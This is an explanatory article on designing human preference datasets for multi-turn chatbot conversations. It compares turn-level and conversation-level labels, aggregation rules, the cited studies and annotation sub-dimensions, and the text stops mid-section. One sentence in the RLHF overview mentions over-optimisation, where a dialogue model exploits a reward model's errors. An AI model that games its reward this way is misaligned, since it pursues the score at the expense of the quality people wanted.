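# Human preference data for multi-turn dialogue: turn-level and conversation-level labels and their sub-dimensions

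## Preference labels and the two levels of a conversation

Human preference data record people's judgements about which of two language model outputs is better. In dialogue, the two outputs can be replies to the same message or whole conversations. Companies and researchers use these data to train and test chatbots. They rely on judgements because nobody has found a way to define a good reply as a rule that a computer could check, though people can recognise one. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

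Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the subject of Lambert's textbook, has three steps in its basic form. A developer starts with a language model that can already answer users' questions. People then compare outputs, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, on their choices. Finally, the first model generates new replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

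The unit of data in the middle step is the preference pair, which consists of two replies to the same prompt and a label from an annotator marking one as chosen and the other as rejected. "Chosen" means only that the reply was preferred to the other one. Both replies may be correct, or both wrong, and Lambert notes that a model can still learn from the comparison. There is also not always a right answer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to text from 2019, the researchers gave contractors written instructions and about 100 example comparisons, but acknowledged that many questions still had no unambiguous answer. The problem was worst for pairs of similar outputs, which were common because both outputs in a training pair came from the same model.

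### From a choice to a score

A reward model has to turn thousands of these choices into a number for each reply. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may be any number, positive or negative, the formula becomes:

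P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the reward model gives reply A a score of 2 and reply B a score of 1. Then r(B) − r(A) is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 / (1 + 0.37) is about 0.73. With a one-point gap, the model therefore predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a two-point gap gives 88%, and a three-point gap gives 95%.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number instead of the next word. They score both replies in each pair, use the formula to calculate the probability of the annotator's choice, and take the negative logarithm of that probability as the error. The error is 0.31 if the chosen reply scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The larger error leads to a larger correction of the scores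 during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

A reward model's preference probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores of the two replies in a pair, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them. Because both replies answer the same prompt, we could even add a different amount for each prompt and fit the data just as well. So if a reward model gives 3.2 to a reply early in a conversation and 1.4 to a later one, we can't conclude from the training pairs that the earlier reply was better, because the two were never compared. Since the raw score is not an absolute measure of quality, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by how often it picks the preferred reply in pairs kept out of training, whether its probabilities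 match the observed frequencies, and how the model trained on it behaves.

A single score also loses information. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that such a score assumes preferences are transitive, so if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. But an annotator might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is kinder, and no three scores can reproduce that cycle. The formula also doesn't distinguish between causes of a split vote. A 73% preference for A over B could come from 100 annotators who are all unsure, or from 73 who are certain of A and 27 who are certain of B.

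In the last step, the developer trains the dialogue model towards higher reward. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model, typically the model before this stage. The penalty is meant to limit what Lambert discusses as over-optimisation: the reward model only approximates people's judgement, and a dialogue model optimised too hard against it ends up exploiting its errors. Some developers skip the reward model, for example by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the dialogue model directly on the pairs. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey not yet peer-reviewed, classes DPO among the "reward-model-free" methods. Both approaches start from the same kind of data, so people who build a preference dataset face much the same questions whichever approach its users choose.

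### One conversation, two kinds of label

Everything so far would apply to a single question and its answer. Conversations add the problem of what, exactly, the annotator is judging.

In an example conversation, a user says that six people are coming to dinner, one of them allergic to nuts, and asks for a main course. The model gives a recipe for vegetable curry. The user then asks for a dessert, and the model suggests an almond tart. Finally, the user asks for a shopping list for both dishes, and the model writes a clearly organized list that includes almonds.

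A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply to it, so this conversation has three turns. The *history* of a reply is everything that comes before it, including the message it answers. The history of the almond tart reply is the whole first turn plus the request for a dessert. In *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on conversations with language models, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) write a conversation as a sequence q₁, r₁, q₂, r₂ and so on, where each q is what the model receives and each r is its response. The history at turn t likewise runs from q₁ up to and including qₜ.

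A *turn-level label*, also called a local label, is a judgement of one reply given the conversation before it. The earlier messages can change the judgement. An annotator who saw only the request for a dessert would find nothing wrong with an almond tart, but one who had read the first message should mark it down. Comparing the tart with a lemon sorbet that the model might have suggested at the same point produces a turn-level preference pair.

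A *conversation-level label*, or global label, is a judgement of the whole conversation. An annotator might compare the dinner exchange with a second conversation that is identical until the final reply, where the model corrects its mistake of suggesting the tart while writing the shopping list, apologises and offers the sorbet instead. The second conversation is plainly better.

The Bradley-Terry formula works at either level. In a turn-level pair, A and B are two replies, and the score of each depends on the shared history. In a conversation-level pair, A and B are complete conversations that need to share only the opening question. The two levels differ in how much text a single judgement has to cover.

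The shopping list shows why turn-level and conversation-level labels can differ. It is a complete and well-organised answer to the user's third message, but it repeats a dangerous mistake. Two annotators who have read the same history will score it differently, one highly because it does what the user asked and the other low because it repeats the mistake. Only written instructions can resolve this disagreement, because the definition of a turn-level label does not.

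Li and colleagues argue that the quality of a turn depends on both its immediate helpfulness and its effect on later turns. A question that looks like a delay at turn two may prevent three turns of confusion afterwards, but an annotator comparing replies at turn two has not seen those later turns. When annotators choose a reply at every turn, the conversation traditionally continues from the chosen one, as Lambert explains, so nobody sees how it would have continued from the rejected one.

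According to Lambert, developers normally collect a preference only on the final prompt of a conversation. That is a turn-level label, even though the annotator may have read ten turns before giving it, so a dataset of long conversations doesn't necessarily contain judgements of whole conversations. A single interface can collect both kinds of judgement, however. In one from Anthropic's early work, which Lambert reproduces, workers chatted with a model, chose between two candidate replies, and could also rate the conversation overall.

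At either level, an annotator can give a single verdict or several. A single verdict that considers all aspects is the *overall preference*. A *sub-dimension* is one named aspect of quality that annotators score separately. On a scale from 0 to 3, the shopping list might earn 3 for clarity, 3 for completeness and 0 for consistency with what the user said earlier. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* calls this kind of scoring a multi-aspect rating and treats it as a list of scores, one for each attribute.

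In the example, the three scores show where the fault lies, which an overall verdict would not. How much the extra scores add for training is less clear. The same survey includes an analysis of HelpSteer3, a preference dataset from NVIDIA, that measured how much information binary choices, numerical scores and written comments each contributed to recovering the annotators' aggregated preference. Binary choices contributed most of the information, and scores and comments added only a modest amount. The comparison favors binary choices, however, because the target was itself a preference. The survey suggests that richer feedback is more useful for narrower aims, such as finding where a chain of reasoning goes wrong.

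### Where the two levels come from

Researchers developed separate scales for replies and for conversations to evaluate dialogue systems, before the current practice of training chatbots on preferences began. Translation software can be scored roughly by counting the words its output shares with a human translation. This works badly for conversation, where a message has many good replies that share hardly any words. Researchers therefore asked people to rate the output, and had to decide what to put on the rating form.

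A workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation took stock of the field in July 2021. In its published account, Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, set out two rating schemes, both adapted from papers of 2020. The turn-level scheme has eight dimensions and comes from work by Finch and Choi. The dialogue-level scheme has eleven and comes from Mehri and Eskenazi. Sorted by where each dimension appears, they look like this:

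| Level | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Turn only | Grammaticality, relevance, emotional understanding, engagingness, proactivity |
| Both | Informativeness, consistency, overall quality |
| Dialogue only | Coherence, error recovery, diversity, topic depth, likeability, understanding, flexibility, inquisitiveness |

Some of these dimensions would be hard to rate at the other level. To judge error recovery, a rater needs to see both the system's mistake and what followed, and to judge diversity, a rater needs to see more than one reply. Grammaticality, by contrast, is easy to judge one reply at a time. The dimensions that appear at both levels are trickier. At the turn level, consistency means that a reply does not contradict what is already known about the system, while at the dialogue level it means that the system's information holds together throughout. A conversation with one contradiction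 in twelve turns would get eleven good marks for consistency at the turn level, but might well get a bad one at the dialogue level.

Mehri and colleagues offered the two schemes as examples of effective practice and said they were not proposing a standard. No standard existed at the time. Most large annotation projects had invented their own scheme, and three research groups had used "fluency", "readability" and "grammaticality" for essentially the same property. The useful dimensions also change as systems improve, since a fluency scale no longer distinguishes between systems once nearly all of them are fluent.

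Mehri and colleagues argue for splitting quality into parts. They conjecture that people may agree fairly well on whether a reply is relevant or factual, and disagree mainly about how much each quality should count towards the total. A restaurant booking service needs to be accurate and has little need to be entertaining, while the order might be reversed for a companion chatbot. If the conjecture is right, separate scores can serve both, with different weights. Mehri and colleagues cite evidence that annotators weigh the qualities differently, but the rest of the claim is an assumption that needs testing against measured agreement.

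They also acknowledged that every added dimension makes annotation slower and more expensive, and that a long form strains the annotator's attention. Collecting turn-level and dialogue-level ratings at the same time raises the cost drastically and can lower the quality of both, depending on how the work is arranged.

The ratings were meant for evaluation, to compare systems and to check automatic metrics against human opinion. Turning ratings of single conversations into a preference pair requires at least two items with a common starting point and a rule for deciding which is preferred.

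### InterMT

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) built *INTERMT*, a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, at Peking University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They started with 15,604 opening questions from public datasets, websites and human writers. Language models with tools to generate, edit and look up images then wrote both the follow-up questions and the answers. This produced about 52,600 multi-turn instances, about 42% of which have five or more turns, with an average of 5.33 images per conversation. Human workers scored individual replies on four sub-dimensions and whole conversations on five, and the published dataset contains 32,459 human preference annotations.

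InterMT is useful because it is one of the few datasets that let one study both levels on the same conversations. However, two of its four turn-level sub-dimensions concern images and are of no use for a text-only dataset. The "user" in each conversation was also a model, so the annotators were judging as onlookers whether a simulated person had got what it asked for. Li and colleagues left multimodal systems out of their survey because the inputs, tasks and evaluation methods differ substantially from those of text. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* argues that the same forms of feedback extend to images, though faults are harder to pinpoint and verify. The two positions are compatible, and InterMT's separate labels for replies and conversations can carry over to text without much trouble, but its figures for agreement and accuracy need checking against text-only data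 before anyone plans a dataset around them.

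## Choosing between judging a reply and judging a whole conversation

Whether annotators judge single replies, whole conversations or both affects which faults they can notice. In an invented example, a user plans a dinner for six over four turns, once with assistant A and once with assistant B. Annotators score each reply, and then the whole conversation, from 0 to 3.

A opens with three attractive themes for the evening. The user asks about one of them, then about a vegetarian guest, then about drinks, and gets a polished, accurate answer each time, but after four turns there is still no menu. B proposes a mushroom risotto in its first reply, in two flat sentences. It adds a starter and a dessert when the user asks for them, and its last reply gives the complete menu with a shopping list.

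| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn average | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Assistant B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.25 | 3 |

The turn averages favour A and the conversation scores favour B, although nobody scored carelessly. Each of A's replies answers the previous message very well. The missing menu is a fault of the whole conversation and doesn't clearly belong to any one turn, since A could have settled on a menu at turn 2, 3 or 4. Telling annotators to mark down replies that make no progress might help a little, and A might then lose a point towards the end. But an annotator at turn 2 can't know whether A is about to settle on something.

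In InterMT, Chen and colleagues found that replies could look plausible and score well one at a time while the conversation drifted in style and left out key steps. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, add repetition and contradiction to the faults that emerge only over many turns. A careful annotator can catch a contradiction in the reply where it occurs. Repetition is harder to attribute to one reply, because a closing question such as "Would you like to know more?" is fine the first time and becomes tiresome only when the chatbot ends every message with it.

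Conversation scores have the opposite weakness. B's 3 shows that the conversation went well, but not which turn made the difference. The shopping list has B's highest turn score, but B could write it only because it had committed to a main course in turn 1, in a reply that earned a 2. A single score can also hide a bad reply among good ones. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) likewise argues that a conversation-level estimate can't identify the turn that pleased or annoyed the user and can dilute the few turns that mattered most. Anyone who trains a model on such labels has to work out which turns earned the score, a problem known as credit assignment.

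### Whether turn scores add up to a conversation score

A conversation score can't always be calculated from turn scores, although collecting only turn scores would be convenient. In the dinner example, the usual rule of averaging them picks the wrong assistant, A. Using the lowest turn score also picks A, whose lowest score is 3 compared with 2 for B. Counting only the last turn gives a tie. Giving later turns more weight narrows the gap, but A scores at least as high as B at every turn, so B can't overtake A under any formula in which a higher turn score never lowers the total. The turn scores don't contain the information about the missing menu, so it can't be calculated from them.

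The main studies of how often real conversations behave like this date from 2021 to 2024. The chatbots in them were far weaker than current ones, so their figures shouldn't serve as estimates for a dataset built today.

The most direct test comes from Amazon. *What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022) used spoken conversations between members of the public and an experimental chatbot on Alexa. Users could rate a conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. For 687 conversations, annotators read the complete transcript, marked each reply as appropriate or not, and rated the conversation on the same scale. The average of the reply marks in each conversation had a correlation of 0.50 with the annotators' ratings and 0.16 with the users' ratings, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relation and 0 none.

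Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. That share is 25% for the annotators' ratings and less than 3% for the users'. Even 25% leaves most of the variation unexplained, and it may be too high because the same annotators marked the replies and rated the conversations. An annotator who has just marked eight of eleven replies as inappropriate is unlikely to rate the conversation 5.

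An average also assumes that every turn counts equally. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2021), a short earlier paper from the same project, reported that later turns had more effect on a conversation's overall rating, but gave no figure for the difference. Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. Their crowdworkers chatted with a model for six turns, marked each reply as it came, and rated the model from 1 to 5 at the end. When the researchers used these marks to predict the final rating, later turns generally carried more weight.

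Smith and colleagues suggest that later turns may influence the final rating more because of recency bias, in which people remember the latest turns best. Psychologists have found that this bias is stronger when people judge immediately, as these workers did. But later turns may also deserve more weight. The first turns of these chats were mostly greetings, which reveal little about a model, and a conversation with a goal succeeds or fails in its last turns. A dataset builder would want to correct for the memory bias but keep any real difference in importance, and the regression can't separate the two.

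*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) had no ratings of whole conversations, so it applied the recency effect to assign an overall score to each of 112 programming conversations. That may be a reasonable stopgap, but scores made this way can't be evidence that later turns matter more.

Labels on individual replies can miss a difference that appears in ratings of the whole conversation. In an experiment by Smith and colleagues, workers marked 39% of the replies as interesting for each of two chatbots. Yet when they rated how interesting each chatbot was overall, the one with extra training on dialogue averaged 3.83 out of 5 and the one without it averaged 3.30. With roughly 70 final ratings per chatbot, this half-point gap is probably more than chance.

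#### The lowest score instead of the average

Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024), in *SODA-EVAL*, argue for using the lowest turn score as the score for the whole conversation. They reason that a conversation with a critical error is not a good one, however many good replies it contains. If a chatbot gives eleven helpful answers about medicines and one dangerous dose, averaging the turn scores hides the dangerous answer.

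The minimum rule, which gives a conversation the score of its lowest-rated reply, is severe. In the paper's own data, GPT-4 scored 122,648 replies in 10,000 dialogues, all written by an earlier model, and rated about 81% of the replies as high quality. Yet most of the dialogues get a 2 out of 5 under the rule, partly because longer conversations have more chances to include a low score. Roughly 9% of the replies scored 2 or lower. If low scores fell at random, about 43% of conversations with six replies would contain at least one, compared with about 68% of conversations with twelve. A chatbot could therefore look worse just because people talked to it for longer.

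The minimum also gives no credit for recovery. An assistant that makes a mistake at turn 2 and corrects it at turn 3 gets the same score as one that never corrects it. Mendonça and colleagues checked GPT-4's scores for single replies against human annotators, but they did not test whether the minimum predicts how people rate whole dialogues. Their argument is sound for errors that nothing later can repair, such as the dangerous dose, but the minimum remains a proposal as a general rule.

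Another option is to count specific behaviours. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) proposes a method in which annotators give yes-or-no labels for particular behaviours at each turn. Its annotators, who had not taken part in the conversations, also rated whole dialogues, rated each turn and chose between pairs of dialogues. In the new method, a dialogue's score for a behaviour is the proportion of turns that show it. This is easier to interpret than an average of quality ratings, because a developer can look up the replies behind a score such as "contradicts itself in 2 of 15 replies". The method would still miss A's failure to settle the menu unless the list of behaviours included it.

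#### Automatic metrics at the two levels

*FineD-Eval* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2022) compares reply-level and dialogue-level scoring using automatic metrics, which are programs that score dialogues without a human rater. Some of these metrics score each reply, and the researchers averaged those scores over the dialogue. Others score the dialogue as a whole. The table shows how closely each metric's scores matched the order in which people ranked the same dialogues, on three sets of human ratings. The figures are rank correlations averaged over several aspects of quality. DEAM was the best existing dialogue-level metric. FineD-Eval, the researchers' own metric, combines three dialogue-level scores and comes in two versions.

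| Set of human ratings | Dialogues | Best turn-level metric, averaged | DEAM | FineD-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FED | 125 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.60–0.62 |
| DSTC9-Interactive | 2,200 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Persona-Eval | 3,316 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.19–0.20 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that dialogue-level metrics are generally better for conversations of several turns, but in their table the advantage is large only on the smallest dataset. On the other two, an averaged turn-level metric beats DEAM, and FineD-Eval leads by a few hundredths. The researchers think the turn-level metrics did well because they combine several sub-metrics, which DEAM does not. They also point out that the DSTC9 dialogues are more than twice as long as those in FED, so the metrics had to truncate some of them, and that human raters agreed less about the DSTC9 dialogues. Because the metrics differ in design and training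 as well as in level, the comparison can't show how much reading the whole dialogue helps.

### Ratings by users and ratings by outsiders

The gap between 0.50 and 0.16 in Amazon's data raises the question of whose judgement a conversation label should record. Ghazarian and colleagues offer several explanations. The annotators could reread the transcript, while a user of a spoken system may have forgotten what happened ten turns earlier. The annotators also saw only text, so they missed the tone of voice. Finally, ratings on a five-point scale tend to vary between people.

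The researchers also had software estimate, from words and voice, how positive each user message was. The average of these estimates had a correlation of 0.38 with the users' ratings, more than double the figure for the annotators' marks. So the ratings were not mostly noise, and they reflected something about the users' experience that the marks had missed. Dataset builders therefore take a risk if they substitute outsiders' turn labels for users' own ratings. Such labels may be a good guide to how outsiders would rate the conversation but a very poor one to whether the user was satisfied.

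Users' own judgements are uncommon in this work. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* lists PARADISE, a 1997 framework, as using direct feedback from the original users, but lists four methods from 2020 to 2023 that do not. The benchmark itself uses feedback from users and applies it to single turns. Asking users may also have a practical advantage. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) suggests that people find talking to a chatbot much more compelling than evaluating somebody else's chat. It examines 400 conversations with four chatbots, rated both by students who held such conversations and by hired crowdworkers.

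PRISM is the largest collection of users' judgements of language models in this group of studies. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Participants wrote their own opening message, received replies from up to four models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation alone, offering two replies at each later turn for the participant to rate. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns.

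PRISM also collects feedback on whole conversations, but not as a score. After the last turn, participants described in their own words what was good, bad or missing, in 29 words on average. They also used sliders to rate qualities such as factuality and helpfulness, but they were told to consider only their first message and the top-rated reply to it, so these ratings don't cover the whole conversation. Without a conversation score, researchers can't use PRISM to settle whether users' turn scores add up to their overall verdict. They could use the written comments to find what users mention about a conversation that their reply scores leave out.

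PRISM also shows why one outsider can't simply stand in for "the user". Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what makes a reply good, because they wanted to record differences between people. Preferences still differed between participants who asked practically the same question. One such group included seven religious and seven non-religious people who asked whether God exists. Some of this disagreement belongs in a dataset meant to capture satisfaction.

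Users are not the best judges of accuracy and safety, however. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction usually can't tell whether the answer is correct. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a person's preferences can conflict with their own interests when they lack information. An expert who reads the transcript with reference works at hand will give a more useful label for these qualities than a satisfied user. The user is still the better judge of whether they got what they came for.

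### What has to stay the same in a comparison

A preference label is informative only if the two items differ in what the annotator is supposed to judge. This is easy at turn 1 of the dinner example because both assistants answer the same message, so an annotator who prefers A's themes to B's risotto is comparing only the two replies.

By turn 3 the histories have diverged, with A's user asking about a vegetarian guest and B's user about dessert. A scores 3 and B scores 2 at that turn, but the different questions may explain part of the difference. Committing to a dish early can even make an assistant's later turns harder. B's user could ask how to keep a risotto from going sticky while the guests eat their starter, but A's user has no dish to ask about yet. The two turn-3 replies are therefore not a valid pair for training a reward model to prefer A's.

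Comparing two complete conversations is legitimate because the annotator is then answering a different question, which is how well each assistant served the user from the same starting request. The differences between the histories should count, since each assistant helped create its own. But the users also shaped them, so if one user happened to ask for a complete menu and the other never did, B may have won partly by luck. To limit this, a dataset builder can fix the opening message, the user's goal, the facts the user knows and the maximum number of turns, and then collect many pairs so that luck evens out.

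Smith and colleagues tried both kinds of comparison on the same chatbots. In the turn-level version, a worker chatted with two models at once, without knowing which was which. After each message, the worker chose the better of two replies, one from each model, and that reply became part of the conversation, so the two replies always shared a history. In the conversation-level version, workers read two finished chats, each between a person and one of the models, and chose the speaker they would prefer for a long conversation. The researchers also derived win rates from workers' ratings of one model at a time. The table shows how often the largest model, BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters, beat three others on the preference question.

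| What the other model lacked | Pairs of replies | Pairs of conversations | Single replies | Single conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Size (90 million parameters) | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Training on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

The researchers expected the large model to be better, so they treated a higher figure as a sign of a more sensitive method. No method was the most sensitive for every pair of models. Comparing replies worked best when the other model had no dialogue training and its replies often made little sense in context. Judging whole conversations was slightly better at detecting the subtler difference in model size.

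Two features of the design complicate the table's comparison between levels. First, the figures for pairs of replies leave out the first turn and count which model won most turns in each conversation. When every turn counts equally, 93% falls to 80% and 74% to 63%. Second, the workers who compared replies were also taking part in the conversation, while those who compared conversations were reading other people's. Smith and colleagues suspect that nonsense is more obvious to someone taking part in a chat, so some of the 23-point gap in the last row may come from this difference.

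Turn-level comparison may hide a model's tendency to contradict or repeat itself. The chosen reply always becomes part of the conversation, so the history soon mixes replies from both models, and neither model continues from only its own replies for long. The method keeps the comparison fair at each turn, but it does not produce the complete conversation that either model would have produced alone.

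Branching lets researchers compare both individual replies and whole conversations. Chen and colleagues built InterMT's conversations as trees. At each round, their system typically kept one to three follow-up questions and two to four answers to each. Answers to the same question share a history, so annotators can compare them directly, and two conversations that split at turn 3 are identical until then. In the dinner example, a researcher could keep the first two turns of A's conversation, let one branch settle on a menu at turn 3 and the other offer more options, and continue both to the end. If, across many such trials, annotators usually preferred the ending of the branch that settled on a menu, that would be evidence about the value of settling at turn 3, which neither a turn score nor a comparison of unrelated conversations could provide.

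The difficulty with branching is that the number of conversations grows exponentially with the number of turns. With two answers at every turn and one follow-up question to each answer, four turns produce 16 conversations and eight produce 256. InterMT pruned its trees for quality, coherence and diversity before annotation. A text-only dataset could save effort by branching only at turns where the replies differ in substance.

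### Which labels to collect

Turn labels work better when an annotator can see the fault in the reply itself, as with nonsense, a false statement or unsafe advice. They also suit short exchanges, and projects where the developer wants to improve the next reply and needs pairs of replies that share a conversation history. Many existing datasets already contain such pairs.

Conversation labels are worth the extra reading time when the user wants something that exists only at the end, such as a menu, a booking or a working program. They are also the natural choice for comparing finished systems, because their conversations will inevitably diverge. Conversation labels may have become more useful as models have improved. Mendonça and colleagues examined 100 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 and compared them with earlier results for older chatbots. Relevance problems, which are often visible from the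 last message alone, fell from 48% to 0%, while coherence problems, which a reader can find only by remembering earlier messages, fell from 15% to 14%. GPT-3.5 is outdated and wrote both sides of those dialogues in one go, so the figures suggest a trend at most.

Long conversations with a goal call for both turn and conversation labels. The conversation label shows whether the user got what they wanted, such as a menu, and the turn labels show where things went wrong. Collecting both need not double the work. Smith and colleagues put reply marks and final ratings for three questions into one form, which took 4.39 hours of workers' time per model, or about 9 hours for two models. Comparing two models on three questions took about 17 hours with pairs of replies and 18 with pairs of conversations. However, the joint form's final ratings varied more when the researchers repeated the measurement,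 and they warn that asking the same worker for both may make the answers artificially similar. Using separate annotators for the two levels would avoid that but cost more.

A builder who is unsure can label a few hundred conversation pairs at both levels before committing the budget. If the conversation with the higher average turn score is nearly always the one labeled better overall, turn labels alone will probably be enough for that kind of conversation. If the two levels often disagree, as with the two dinner assistants, the builder will also need conversation labels.

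## Defining the sub-dimensions

When annotators rate only the overall quality of a reply or conversation, one may judge accuracy and another tone. Sub-dimensions prevent this by specifying what to judge, provided they are defined clearly enough for annotators working independently to apply them in the same way.

For InterMT, Chen and colleagues chose nine sub-dimensions after several rounds of discussion with their annotation team. The table paraphrases the definitions in their guidelines.

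| Level | Sub-dimension | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | Image-text consistency | The text matches the pictures in that turn and covers their key details |
| Turn | Visual quality | The pictures look natural, with no distorted shapes, impossible lighting or misplaced limbs |
| Turn | Contextual coherence | The reply follows logically from the earlier conversation and doesn't contradict it |
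| Turn | Text quality | The writing is clear, correct and well organised, without repetition |
| Conversation | Context awareness | The model remembers what came before and uses it, instead of treating each turn as a fresh start |
| Conversation | Helpfulness and completeness | The model follows every instruction and ends up delivering a complete solution |
| Conversation | Crucial step recognition | The model carries out the steps that the task depends on, in a sensible order, without irrelevant ones |
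| Conversation | Image-text consistency | Text and pictures match throughout, and every picture the task needs is there |
| Conversation | Style coherence | The pictures keep the same style and show the same subjects from turn to turn, without being near-copies |

Crucial step recognition is the least familiar of the nine. The guidelines illustrate it with a lesson on drawing a cat, where the learner should sketch the outline, refine the face, adjust the proportions and then add colour. A model that tells the learner to add colour before drawing the outline loses points, even if its advice on colour is excellent.

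Contextual coherence and context awareness are nearly the same quality, scored at the turn level and the conversation level respectively. If the model contradicts itself at turn 4, that turn's coherence score and the whole conversation's awareness score both drop.

A text-only dataset could keep five of the nine sub-dimensions. Style coherence isn't one of them, despite its name, because it covers the look of the generated pictures, not the writing. None of the nine measures factual accuracy separately, a gap that matters more for text than for pictures. Factual errors can lower the scores for helpfulness and image-text consistency, but users of the dataset can't look up which replies were false.

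### Scoring a conversation with the anchors

A definition names a quality, but annotators also need to know how much of it earns a 2 and how much earns a 3. The written description of what earns a given score is a scoring anchor. Chen and colleagues wrote one for every score from 0 to 3 on each sub-dimension, and an extra one for a score of −1 on style coherence. In paraphrase, the anchors for two of the conversation-level sub-dimensions are:

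| Score | Helpfulness and completeness | Context awareness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The replies are irrelevant or so wrong that the user can't complete the task | The model ignores the history, and its replies contradict it or have nothing to do with it |
| 1 | The model meets part of the request, but something critical is missing or a major error gets in the way | The model remembers some of the history, but noticeably loses information or confuses roles |
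| 2 | The model largely completes the task, with minor omissions or errors that affect the result | The model keeps most of the history, with an occasional minor inconsistency |
| 3 | The model meets every requirement accurately, in a logical order and with nothing missing | The model understands the whole history, loses nothing and contradicts nothing |

Here is an invented conversation to score. A user asks for a two-day city itinerary for herself and her father, who can't manage stairs. The model suggests a plan with a museum on the second afternoon. The user says she doesn't want the museum and would like something outdoors, and the model suggests a botanical garden with level paths. Finally, she asks for the whole plan as one list to print, with opening hours. The model writes a tidy list with all the opening hours and no stairs on either day, but it includes the museum instead of the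 garden.

A 2 seems right for helpfulness because the list is nearly finished but one error affects the result. For context awareness, 1 is the better score. The model kept track of the stairs through all three turns but not the garden. This lapse is hard to call minor because Chen and colleagues give repeating a suggestion the user has already rejected as an example of what to avoid.

Another annotator could defend a 1 for helpfulness or a 2 for context awareness, because the anchors rely on words such as "minor", "major" and "noticeable". A builder can reduce this disagreement by having every annotator apply the same concrete rule, for example that an error is major if the user would have to ask again to get it fixed. Under that rule, the list earns a 1 for helpfulness as well.

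Like InterMT, *UltraFeedback* (2023), a dataset of model replies scored by GPT-4, has vague anchors. On its 1-to-5 scale for instruction following, a reply that attends to both the goal and the restrictions but has "slight deviations" gets a 3, while one with "minor deviations" gets a 4. It is hard to see how any judge, human or model, could tell these apart consistently.

The museum lowered both helpfulness and context awareness in the example, but the two scores can also differ. If the model had kept the garden and left out the opening hours, helpfulness would still be about 2. Context awareness could be 3, because the user asked for the hours in the latest message and the reply would have missed nothing from earlier ones.

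### Missing pictures and default scores

Anchors describe ordinary cases, but annotators also need a rule for when a sub-dimension doesn't apply. InterMT's rules for this concern images, but text-only datasets will face the same problem. For example, annotators can't judge how well a model recovers from errors if the conversation contains no errors.

If only one turn of a conversation contains a picture, there is no second picture to compare its style with, so annotators give style coherence a default score of 3. This keeps the form complete, but a 3 can mean either that the pictures matched perfectly or that there was nothing to match. If six out of ten conversations get the default and the other four average 1.5, the mean is 2.4, which hides how badly the model did when it had to keep a consistent style across pictures.

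The default can also affect comparisons, since InterMT's annotators based their preferences on the aggregated scores. A conversation with one picture automatically gets a 3 for style, while one with four pictures in slightly different tones gets a 2, so including more pictures can lower a conversation's score.

If the task called for a picture and the model produced none, style coherence is −1, lower than the 0 for pictures in clashing styles. The penalty is reasonable, but it has nothing to do with style. The missing picture can also lower turn-level image-text consistency, conversation-level image-text consistency, and helpfulness, so one fault can lower scores on four of the nine sub-dimensions.

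For the turn-level image-text score, annotators normally compare the text with the picture generated in that turn. If the user asked the model to analyse an uploaded picture, they compare the text with the upload instead. This works well because in both cases the score concerns something the model did. The rule for visual quality is harder to defend. When the model generates no picture, annotators rate the one in the user's message, so a user's blurred photo can lower the score of a turn in which the model only wrote text.

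A dataset builder can avoid most of these problems by adding two codes, "not applicable" and "required but missing". Neither is a number, so neither can be averaged by accident, and anyone who wants to penalise missing pictures can still count the "required but missing" codes.

### Three meanings of grounding

"Grounding" is an especially confusing term on annotation forms because it has several meanings. It can mean that a source or a picture supports what the model wrote, that the user and the model have understood each other, or that the model is still working towards what the user wanted. A reply can be grounded in one of these senses but not in another.

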